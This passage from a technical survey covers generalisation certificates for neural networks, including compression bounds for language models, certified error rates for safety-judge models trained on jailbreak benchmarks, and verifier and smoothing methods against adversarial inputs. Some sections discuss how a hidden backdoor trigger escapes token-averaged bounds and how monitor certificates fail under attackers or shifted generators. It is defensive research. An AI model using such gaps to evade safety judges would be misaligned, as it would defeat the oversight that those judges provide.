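Some tables also list a certificate of 40.9% for ImageNet from the same paper, for a network trained on half the data and certified on the other half. The best subspace dimension was zero, so the second half did not change the network. The bound is then in effect a held-out test, an objection García-Pérez and colleagues also raised. Lotfi and colleagues prefer data-free priors because such a test does not explain why networks generalise.

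They attribute this to structure in real data, which lets a short description fit it. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every certificate was 100%, whatever the subspace dimension. This is unavoidable because a network that reproduces a list of labels amounts to a compressed file of that list. There are far fewer short files than possible lists, so fewer than one random list in $2^{c-1}$ can be shortened by $c$ bits. The real CIFAR-10 labels take up 20.3 kilobytes as a plain list, while the best network and the information needed to correct its mistakes take up 8.6 kilobytes together.

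The effect of network width counts against this explanation. Wider networks usually generalise better in practice, but their compressed size rose slowly with width, and the best CIFAR-10 certificate came from a network with only slightly more weights than there were training images. Lotfi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that better compression might reverse this pattern.

### Language models with whole documents as data points

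A language model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its usual loss is the cross-entropy on the token that came next, measured here in bits. A loss of 4 bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among $2^4 = 16$ tokens. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so any bound above that is vacuous.

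Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to solve two problems before they could apply the coding bound. Tokens in a text depend on one another, which breaks the i.i.d. assumption. They therefore treated each document as one data point and used the average loss over its tokens. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's prediction with uniform guessing:

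$$p(\text{token}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}}(\text{token}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss on a token can never exceed 18.9 bits, and the mixing raises it by at most 0.15 bits.

With only eight million data points, the description has to be very short. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch with a method they call SubLoRA, which builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA confines the change in each selected weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, and SubLoRA also confines the entries of those matrices to a random subspace. The table gives losses in bits per token for the 124-million-weight model.

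| Training method | Bound | Loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The SubLoRA bound is only 1.6 bits above the measured loss of the model it covers, but that model's loss is 6.2 bits higher than an ordinary GPT-2's. Its loss is equivalent to a uniform choice among about 1,500 tokens, compared with 20 for the ordinary model. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the certified model often writes ungrammatical text. The certified upper bound on its top-1 error, the share of tokens for which its best guess is wrong, is 96.4%.

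Lotfi and colleagues also trained models with up to 849 million weights and conclude that larger models are more compressible and have better bounds. They say this disproves the claim that large models are merely better at regurgitating their training data. The evidence for these conclusions is thin. The bounds for the four larger models lie between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, at most 0.17 below the smallest model's, and two of the four have a worse top-1 certificate than the smallest. The bounds also apply to heavily compressed versions of the models, so they don't show what the ordinary models do. Lotfi and colleagues tried far fewer settings on the larger models and expect that better bounds are possible for them.

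This work also estimated the empirical risk from a random sample of documents, a technique that is useful well beyond it. Computing the risk on all of OpenWebText would have taken three days on eight GPUs. Using 10,000 documents took 45 minutes on one GPU and required an added term for the sampling error, about 0.23 bits in this setting.

### Single tokens as data points

OpenWebText averages more than a thousand tokens per document. If each token counted as a data point, the same certificate would allow a description more than a thousand times as long. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens as data points without assuming that they are independent.

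At each position, compare the loss on the token that actually came next with the loss expected given the text so far. The difference may depend on the earlier tokens, but its expected value, given those tokens, is always zero. A running total of such differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale with bounded steps can drift, and the limit has the same form as for independent data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network $h$ in the code,

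$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss on token } i \,\big|\, \text{text before } i\big] \;\le\; r(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $\Delta$ is the range of the loss. (In the full version, $\Delta$ may vary from token to token, and a small added layer in the model chooses how much smoothing each token gets.)

The extra data points make drastic compression unnecessary. Lotfi and colleagues took trained models, rounded their weights and measured the size of the resulting file. They used the OpenWebText data set for GPT-2. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, they used versions with two bits per weight and the Amber data set, which has 1.2 trillion tokens.

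| Model | Weights | Bound in bits per token | Top-1 error certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.14 | 56.2% |

(The paper's main table gives 6.39 bits for LLaMA2-70B. The full list in its appendix assigns almost exactly that figure to the chat version and 6.14 to the plain model.)

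The bound for GPT-2 small dropped from 12.12 to 7.61 bits, and the certified model generates fluent text. The bound is still about three bits above the 4.35 that the ordinary model of that size scored on validation text in the earlier study. For LLaMA2, the paper shows the training loss beside the bounds, not a held-out loss. Working back from the top-1 certificates suggests that rounding from four bits per weight to two raised the 7-billion-weight model's error on the sample by two or three percentage points, a small loss of performance compared with SubLoRA's.

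Larger models have worse bounds here, the opposite of the earlier paper's finding. At two bits per weight, the description of LLaMA2-7B adds about 6 percentage points to its top-1 certificate, and the description of LLaMA2-70B adds about 20. The larger model makes fewer mistakes on the sample, but the improvement is too small to offset the larger addition.

For comparison with GPT-2's 7.61 bits, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows the previous few. The best chain used only one preceding token and reached 10.5 bits. Longer contexts made the tables so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits with four preceding tokens. The GPT-2 certificate therefore reflects more than word frequencies and common pairs.

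### What the token-level bound averages over

The token-level bound has a serious limitation, which Lotfi and colleagues state. Its left-hand side is an average over contexts already in the sample, so it limits the loss only when the beginning of each text is kept and the next token is redrawn. It gives no guarantee for a new context, and almost every prompt in actual use is new. The document-level bound does cover new documents from the same source.

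When a context has only one possible continuation, as in the last line of a well-known poem, redrawing the next token gives the same token again. A model that has memorised the line therefore scores perfectly on both sides of the inequality, and the bound gives no information beyond the training loss.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts have more than one plausible next token. They used LLaMA2-7B to estimate the entropy of the next token, which measures how spread out the possibilities are, and found that it was high on average, even 768 tokens into a text. A model therefore can't do well by repeating the tokens it was trained on. They also estimated the left-hand side for GPT-2 models of different sizes and compared it with published results on other language tasks. The correlation was 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity, another measure of prediction loss.

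The first part of the reply is convincing, since a low bound does require the model to have learned something about which tokens are plausible. The correlations are weaker evidence because they come from a single family of four models, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate strongly across that family. Neither point extends the theorem's guarantee to new contexts.

The theorem applies as it stands to some tasks, such as antibody design. Biologists often start from a known sequence and use a model to identify plausible changes, so the contexts of interest can be the ones in the data. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

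### Growing the data along with the model

LLaMA2-70B has a worse bound than LLaMA2-7B partly because both bounds use the same 1.2 trillion tokens. Developers normally train larger models on more text. For a fixed computing budget, the best results come from about 20 tokens per weight, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) examines how the bound changes as models grow under this rule. It uses the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and whose training data and intermediate versions are public.

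They also replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss actually varies, as the binary KL divergence does for independent data. Let $N$ be the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens and $b$ the number of bits per weight. The description length per token, in nats, is then

$$C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

and the loss of a rounded and smoothed version of the model is at most

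$$r(h) + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \big(r(q)-r(h)\big)$$

where $r(h)$ is the training loss of the original model, $r(q)$ that of the rounded one, and $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss. The term $\sqrt{2C}$ pays for the smoothing.

Finzi and colleagues give typical values for three bits per weight. The term $C\ln V$ is about 1.2 nats, the smoothing 0.5, the rounding 0.1 and the variation 0.03. Together they add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of around 2, which gives a bound of 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, per token, compared with 15.6 bits for guessing. With the older square-root term, the same description would add about 3 nats. Apart from the smoothing, the certified version is only about 0.1 nats worse than the original on the training data.

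As models grow under the Chinchilla rule, $N/D$ stays at about 1/20, while the variation in the loss and the increase in loss from rounding both fall. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the gap between training loss and expected loss must shrink with scale. In their example, though, the variation and rounding terms make up less than a tenth of the gap. The other two terms depend on $C$, which falls only if larger models need fewer bits per weight. To show that they do, Finzi and colleagues bound the information that passes from the data into the model during training, and find that it grows more slowly than the number of weights.

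Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model takes less compute to run after training. Finzi and colleagues note that this makes the bound even tighter. The bound still applies to the expected loss over contexts in the training data.

### What a bound on next-token loss means for safety

A low next-token loss means that a model predicts text from its training source well. That source contains false statements, abuse and instructions for crimes. A model that predicted it perfectly would get the best bound, but it would also produce all of these about as often as they occur in the source.

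Training that improves a model's behavior can worsen its certificate. LLaMA2-Chat-7B, which Meta tuned for dialogue and safer answers, has a bound of 4.54 bits, worse than the base model's 4.28. Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern at every model size they tested and attribute it to the tuning, which hurts next-token prediction on ordinary text. A safety team would not consider this a defect, because a chat model isn't supposed to answer the way an average web page would continue.

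Rare failures hardly affect an average over tokens. Suppose a hidden trigger phrase makes a model misbehave, and the phrase affects one token in ten million. Even if the loss on each of those tokens rose to the maximum of 18.9 bits, the average would rise by only about two millionths of a bit. Users also write prompts that differ from the training text, attackers do so deliberately, and a chat model mostly continues text that it wrote itself. The distribution in the theorem covers none of these cases, whether the data points are documents or tokens.

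The researchers' stated goal is to understand why language models generalise, and the 2023 paper on document-level bounds warns that generalisation bounds may miss important features of these models, such as biases.

Some of the newest work applies the coding method to losses that matter more directly to users. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) certify how often a model solves problems in areas like mathematics and programming. Lamb and colleagues certify how often a safety judge errs. Both keep the description short by coding only the change fine-tuning makes to an existing model.

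## Certifying only the fine-tuned part of a language model

At two bits per weight, LLaMA2-7B takes up 14 billion bits, and a certificate for the whole model has to count all of them. With 1.2 trillion tokens of data, the resulting bound was still meaningful. A team that adapts an existing model to one task often has only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples, far too few for a description of that length. However, most of those bits come from the existing model rather than from the team's examples.

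The code-length prior requires only that the team fix the decoder before seeing the sample. The decoder can contain the entire pretrained model, so the description only has to specify the update made by fine-tuning. The description length that enters the bound is therefore the length of the update, regardless of the pretrained model's size. The certificate covers the complete fine-tuned model, but the team has to assume that the pretrained model does not depend on the certification sample.

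### Safety judges

A guard model, or safety judge, is a language model that labels another model's prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, so that a system can block the unsafe ones. Lamb and colleagues certify five of them: Meta's Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Each data point is a prompt and the response of a fixed model, the generator. The risk is the probability that the judge mislabels a new pair from the same source.

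The data come from four public benchmarks. Egida contains jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and responses to them from ten open-weight models. OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts. The responses in Aegis 2.0 come from Mistral-7B, and those in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B. Lamb and colleagues use the same examples to train the judge and to certify it, and measure its error on a separate test set.

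### From millions of bits to 80

Every LoRA certificate in the study is vacuous because ordinary LoRA updates are far too long. On BeaverTails they take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and even the shortest adds 1.9 nats per example.

TinyLoRA, a recent method by Morris and colleagues, trains far fewer numbers. It factorises each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ into directions and their strengths, keeps the $r$ strongest directions, and changes only how they mix:

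$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W_0$, and a random seed generates the small matrices $P_i$. Training sets only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. In the tied version, all the matrices in a layer share the same $v_i$. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so with $u=1$ this version trains 32 numbers in total.

Rounded to two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. But the decoder also needs a scale, the factor that turns the stored values −1, 0 and 1 back into real numbers. With a 16-bit scale for every layer, the scales add 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues propose a variant, LoRA-GT, in which all layers share one scale, so the update takes 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

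An 80-bit description needs 11 more bits to mark where it ends, for a total of 91 bits, or 63 nats. (A real description also records the random seed, a compression flag and the chosen settings, which add a few bits.) With $\delta = 0.05$ and the 792 examples of Egida, the logarithmic term is 6.7, so $B = 69.8/792 = 0.088$. If the judge errs on 10% of the sample, inverting the binary KL divergence gives a certificate of about 27%. With the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, the same update and empirical risk give 10.7%.

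Under the same assumptions, the error bound for the 576-bit version would be 59% on Egida, which is worse than tossing a coin, and 11.7% on BeaverTails. Sharing the scale therefore turns a vacuous bound into a meaningful one when labels are scarce, but lowers the bound by only a percentage point when they are plentiful.

### The certificates for the five judges

The table gives the range of error rates across the five judges, with 95% confidence. LoRA-XS is an intermediate method whose updates take a few thousand bits.

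| Benchmark | Examples | LoRA-XS certificate | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 96.1–99.6% | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 88.5–96.5% | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 31.5–39.7% | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3–24.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

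On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT certificates are within two percentage points of the test error. They are among the tightest PAC-Bayes certificates for language models of this size, and they bound a deployable judge's error rate rather than its next-token loss.

The compact update makes the judge less accurate than ordinary LoRA does. On BeaverTails, its test error is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss as generally small, which is fair for most of the BeaverTails results but understates the loss elsewhere. On Egida, the error of all three Qwen judges rises by more than half. On Aegis, the smaller Llama Guard misclassifies 28.2% of the test set with LoRA-GT and 11.8% with LoRA. Most of the gap comes from training so few numbers, since it is already present before rounding.

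Rounding adds error too. At two bits per number, it raises the LoRA-GT judges' empirical risk by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 points at four bits. The shorter code is still worth the added error on the two small benchmarks, where each bit has a larger effect on the bound. On the two large benchmarks, four bits give better certificates on average.

The study also certifies the Brier score of the judge's stated probabilities. The certificates are between 0.129 and 0.160 on BeaverTails and between 0.307 and 0.337 on Egida. A judge that always states a probability of one half scores exactly 0.25 on any data. All five Egida certificates are worse than this, and so is one of the five for OpenAI Moderation. Lamb and colleagues still count the Egida certificates as non-vacuous because they are below 1.

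Lamb and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the update affects the certificate more than the size of the model. This fits the BeaverTails results, where the certificate is 17.4% for the smallest Qwen judge and 16.9% for the largest. But the method partly guarantees this result, because the pretrained weights add nothing to the bound. A larger model can affect the bound only by making fewer or more errors, or by having more layers to update. The result tables also omit the judges' error rates before fine-tuning, which would show how much the 80 bits contribute.

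The certified error rate counts both missed harms and false alarms. If only 5% of responses are harmful, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 5%. A team that mainly fears missed harms should certify the error rate on harmful examples separately, though this leaves a smaller sample.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports non-vacuous bounds for LoRA updates to Llama-2 models, using a Gaussian prior over the update. This appears to contradict the finding that ordinary LoRA gives only vacuous bounds. However, the reported bounds count each token as a data point, while a prompt and response have a single safety label, so the result does not apply to a judge's error rate on labelled pairs.

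### Models that learn to solve problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or coding. The natural certificate is a lower bound on the model's accuracy on new problems. Zhu and colleagues first had to deal with an extra source of randomness, because a language model samples its answer and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

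Their solution moves the randomness out of the model. At each step, the model assigns a score to every possible token. They divide each score by the sampling temperature, add independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. Once the noise is fixed, the answer is a deterministic function of the prompt and the weights. The noise does not depend on the weights, so the proof can treat it as part of the data.

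The bound holds however the team finds the update, so Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher. The teacher is the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B with a large LoRA update, which they never need to describe. A student with a TinyLoRA update then generates its own answers, and the teacher provides a training signal for every token. The student's update has 3,984 numbers, rounded to five levels. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update's description was on average nearly 15,000 times shorter than that of the teacher's update. Training the compact update without a teacher lowered the certified accuracy by 15 points on average.

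With $m$ training prompts, $k$ sampled answers per prompt and an update of $C$ bits, the certificate is the measured accuracy minus

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln\frac{3}{\delta}}{2m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{3}{\delta}}{2m_0}}$$

The last term is there because they measured the accuracy on a random subset of $m_0 = 4{,}096$ prompts, with 64 answers to each. Putting the published sizes into the formula with $\delta = 0.05$ gives the following deductions:

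| Domain | Prompts | Update (bits) | Deduction from measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The certified accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the original model. This is a stronger result than beating chance, because it shows that the gain from training extends beyond the training problems. But the result took more than 400,000 automatically checked problems in every domain. Few safety tasks have comparable data, because a program usually cannot decide whether a response is harmful.

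### Prompts

A team can also keep the weights fixed and change only the model's prompt. The update is then a piece of text, and the probability a language model assigns to that text serves as a natural prior. Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. With thousands of examples, they obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error on image classification.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, computed PAC-Bayes bounds for prompts using 150 to 300 examples. The prompts instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments, and an automatic search looked for one with a low bound. Giving the prior model the topic in advance reduced the complexity term for the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 to 26.9 nats. The search then found "Is this hate speech?", which lowered the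 term to 17.4 nats, or about 25 bits. A long prompt that the search had optimised for accuracy alone had a term of 83.3 nats and a vacuous bound.

The best certificate bounded the error at 46.8%, with 90% confidence, for a prompt whose test error was 11.2%. Madras and colleagues concede that this is probably too high to be useful. The bound is loose partly because their formula only approximates the inverted binary KL divergence. Judging by the published figures, the sample had about 256 examples, and inverting the divergence with that number gives roughly 31% for the same prompt. A strict version would also need the small correction for sample sizes not fixed in advance, because the search tested promising prompts on more examples than others.

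They also tried a prior they had optimised on prompts from an earlier search, which gave a looser bound of 69.5%. Such a prior is valid only if the earlier search used different examples from those used to compute the bound.

### Training by comparisons

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, limit the description length through the training method itself. An algorithm proposes a random change to the model, compares the result with the best version so far on the whole training set, and records only which of the two did better. Each comparison yields one bit. After $b$ comparisons, anyone with the original model, the algorithm and its random seed can reconstruct the final model from $b$ bits, even if the algorithm changed a hundred thousand weights. With $s$ examples, the probability that the measured and true accuracy differ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

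$$2\cdot 2^{b}\,e^{-2s\varepsilon^2}$$

This is the old argument of counting networks, and it works because there are few to count. The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,473 training examples. With 150 comparisons and 95% confidence, the formula gives a maximum gap of 8.5 points.

That gap is larger than the gains from training. After 150 comparisons, average test accuracy rose by 0.3 points for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.5 for its instruction-tuned version and 2.9 for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Testing the original models on the same examples would involve no choice among models, so the gap would be only 1.6 points. The trained models therefore have a lower certified accuracy than the original models would have had.

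Labiad and colleagues improve the method by making several short runs and keeping the best result. Three runs of 100 comparisons can end in at most $3\cdot 2^{100}$ models, whereas one run of 300 can end in $2^{300}$. In one such experiment, accuracy rose by 7.1 points, about equal to the gap the formula allows. The method is also slow because every comparison needs a full pass over the training set.

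### Whether the base model has seen the data

All these certificates are void if the base model was trained on the certification sample. The base model can still contain a lot of information about the task, including from training on other examples from the same source.

Suppose a base model had memorised the labels of all 792 Egida examples and guessed on everything else. With an 80-bit update, it could get a certificate that its risk is at most 8.4%, although its true risk would be 50%. In a small pipeline, replacing the labels with random ones exposes such a leak. That test does not help here because the team would have to retrain the base model on the random labels.

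Lamb and colleagues say only that the four benchmarks are standard evaluation sets and that they are not aware of the base models having trained on them. This is weak reassurance, because for Aegis and BeaverTails they certify on the official training portions, which other developers use for training. *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained mainly on BeaverTails. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists one earlier guard trained on BeaverTails and another trained on Aegis. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) appears to include both among its data sources as well as its benchmarks.

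Public documents do not establish whether any judge in the study saw the certification examples during training. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, some with human labels, but the report's description of the data does not name the sources of those labels. The team had access to BeaverTails, since it reports results on the test set and used BeaverTails prompts to build another benchmark. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) notes that the training data for Meta's original Llama Guard is private.

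The published figures allow a partial check for memorisation. A judge that had memorised the training portion of BeaverTails should do much better there than on the test portion. For the largest Qwen judge, the certificate of 16.9% implies an empirical risk of about 16.0%, almost the same as its test error of 16.2%, so simple memorisation of the training portion is unlikely. The check would not detect a model that had seen both portions, and it cannot restore the guarantee, which requires independence.

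Contamination is at least as hard to rule out for the other certificates. Zhu and colleagues built their training sets from public collections, including benchmarks such as MMLU, that were released before their base model came out in February 2026. They list two limitations, distribution shift and the model's modest size, but not contamination. GSM8K had also been public for years before the release of the models that Labiad and colleagues trained on it. Differential privacy, which some work uses for learned priors, could in theory cover the base model too, but none of these studies has such a guarantee.

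The simplest remedy is to collect the certification data after the developer releases the base model's weights. The model cannot depend on examples that did not exist when training ended. A company with its own recent conversations can do this easily if it pays for labels and records the conversations' dates. Anyone who relies on a public benchmark has to trust the developer's account of the training data.

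### Changes that void the certificate

A judge's certificate also depends on the model that the judge monitors. The distribution in the theorem depends on that model's weights, its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), its sampling settings and the prompts that users send. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies, even if the judge stays the same. The BeaverTails certificates, for example, apply only to responses from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model far weaker than those companies deploy today.

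A certificate for a mixture of generators also does not cover each generator separately. Egida's responses come from ten models. If each model supplied a tenth of the responses, a judge with an overall error rate of 36% could be wrong about every response from three of the models.

Lamb and colleagues point out that recomputing the certificate for an existing judge takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution, though the labels may be expensive. If the team fixed the judge before collecting that sample, the new certificate no longer needs a penalty for the judge's description and is an ordinary test on fresh data. Zhu and colleagues use this shortcut to test each of their students in the other three domains. The student trained on mathematics had a certified accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's measured accuracy. The student trained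 on database queries had a certified accuracy on mathematics about four points below the original model's measured accuracy in that domain.

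## Combining the bound with properties proved by a verifier

A safety judge's PAC-Bayes certificate does not cover an attacker who keeps making small changes to an input until the label flips. A formal verifier can prove that no such change will flip the label, but only around particular inputs. Researchers have tried several ways to combine the two guarantees, which differ mainly in what the verifier has to examine.

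### How verifiers work

To prove that a network labels every picture in a region as a 7, a verifier has to show that no other digit scores higher on any of them. Exact verifiers do this with the constraint solving that Huang outlines. A ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLUs, and each ReLU is either on or off, so the solver splits the problem into cases and rules them out. If 50 ReLUs could be either on or off within the region, there may be $2^{50}$ cases, about a quadrillion. Solvers can discard large groups of cases at once, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of such ReLUs.

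Interval bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper limits on a layer's inputs, and split its weight matrix into a positive part $W_+$ and a negative part $W_-$. Apart from constant terms, the limits on the outputs are, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) writes them,

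$$l' = W_+\,l + W_-\,u, \qquad u' = W_+\,u + W_-\,l$$

The limits swap places because a negative weight turns a large input into a small output. The verifier calculates these limits layer by layer. If the lower limit on the right label's score is above the upper limit on every other score, the network gives the right label throughout the region. *TorchLean* (2026) includes this last step as a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

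The intervals can be too wide because interval propagation treats units that depend on the same input as if they varied independently. Suppose the input $x$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, one hidden unit computes $x$, another computes $x-0.1$, and the network outputs "day" when the first exceeds the second. The difference is always 0.1, so the label never changes. Interval propagation bounds the first unit between 0.6 and 0.8 and the second between 0.5 and 0.7, so it bounds the difference only between −0.1 and 0.3, which doesn't rule out a change of label. Cutting the input range into four equal pieces would rule it out, since the difference is then at least 0.05 on each piece, but an image has hundreds or thousands of input values to cut. Convex relaxation instead propagates linear formulas through the network, and in this example it gives the exact difference.

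According to *Position* (2025), convex relaxation is usually tighter and interval propagation is more general, but both take too much time and memory for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. Training with interval propagation can compensate for loose intervals, because the network learns weights that make the proof easy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that networks trained this way currently achieve the best results, even though the limits from interval propagation are relatively loose.

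### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's insides. It turns a network $f$ into a new classifier $g$. For each input, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every input value many times over, and outputs the label that $f$ gives most often. Suppose $f$ gives the winning label with probability at least $p_A$, where $p_A$ is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then keeps its label under every change to the input with a Euclidean length below

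$$s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$, and most of the old and new clouds still overlap if $d$ is small compared with $s$. In the worst case, the probability of the winning label falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/s)$, which stays above one half until $d$ reaches the radius in the formula. With $s = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.977$, the radius is 1.

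The method works with any classifier because it treats the network as a black box, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasises. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to reach a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, this limit lets an attacker change one value by half its range, or all of the roughly 150,000 values by about 0.13% of their range each.

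The proof covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, which is slow because each prediction requires many runs of $f$. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) ranks smoothing as the strongest certification method at the time, with slowness as its main weakness. Because $p_A$ cannot be computed exactly, the user estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. Each guarantee therefore has its own small failure probability, unlike a solver's proof.

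### Counting an unproved example as an error

The most direct way to combine a verifier with a PAC-Bayes bound is to change the loss. For a chosen radius $\rho$, let

$$\ell_\rho(h;x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \text{ within } \rho \text{ of } x\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This loss lies between 0 and 1, so all the earlier theorems apply to it unchanged. The resulting certificate bounds the adversarial risk, the error rate when an attacker may move each new input by up to $\rho$. For a given posterior, the stricter requirement changes only the empirical risk term in the bound, because the KL divergence depends only on the distributions over weights.

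Rare flaws become much easier to detect. In the first section, a sample of 60,000 inputs would almost certainly miss Network A's bad strip near 0.7 if the strip were one ten-millionth wide. With $\rho = 0.05$, every input within 0.05 of the strip counts as an error, which is about 10% of all inputs, so the sample will contain some 6,000 of them. (Another 10% fail because they lie within 0.05 of the true boundary between day and night, where even a perfect network has to change its label.)

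Verifiers often run out of time, and incomplete ones such as interval propagation often fail to find a proof that exists. The team counts all these unresolved examples as errors, so the empirical risk it computes is at least as large as the actual empirical risk. The certificate remains valid because the inverted bound increases with the empirical risk. The table continues the worked example with 60,000 pictures, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and $\delta = 0.05$. In this example, the verifier finds a nearby counterexample for 5% of the pictures and times out on another 4%.

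| Counted as an error | Empirical risk | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 3% | 15.4% |
| Wrong label or a known counterexample | 8% | 23.5% |
| Wrong label, known counterexample or time-out | 12% | 29.1% |

Only the last row is a valid upper bound on the adversarial risk. The row above it would also be valid if a faster verifier proved the network robust on every input that timed out. Time-outs add 5.6 points to the bound, which a better verifier could remove without retraining the network.

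The same number is also an upper bound on how often the verifier will fail to find a proof for a new input, provided that its verdict depends only on the network and the input. A limit on the number of solver steps preserves this condition, but a time limit in seconds breaks it because the verdict then depends on how busy the computer is. The certificate for the adversarial risk is valid whether or not this condition holds.

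The number of proofs is a more serious obstacle. A Gibbs certificate that uses 150,000 sampled networks and 60,000 pictures would need up to nine billion proofs. A certificate for a single network, based on a single draw or a description length, needs only one proof per picture. The team can also verify a random subset of the pictures and add a term for the sampling error, as Lotfi and colleagues did for language models.

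### Certificates for smoothed networks

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski et al., 2024) computes certificates of this type using smoothing instead of a solver. A workshop version, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski et al., 2023), decides against exact verifiers because they require too much computation for larger networks and because most of the networks drawn from the posterior would have had to be robust already.

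The noise in a Gibbs predictor's weights makes robustness harder to achieve. In a linear classifier with weights $w$, an attacker with radius $\rho$ can lower the correct label's score by $\rho\|w\|$. Adding random noise to the weights makes $\|w\|$ larger on average, and Mustafa and colleagues prove that the expected adversarial loss rises with it. Input smoothing counteracts this effect because it keeps the sensitivity of $g$ at or below $1/s$ whatever the weights are.

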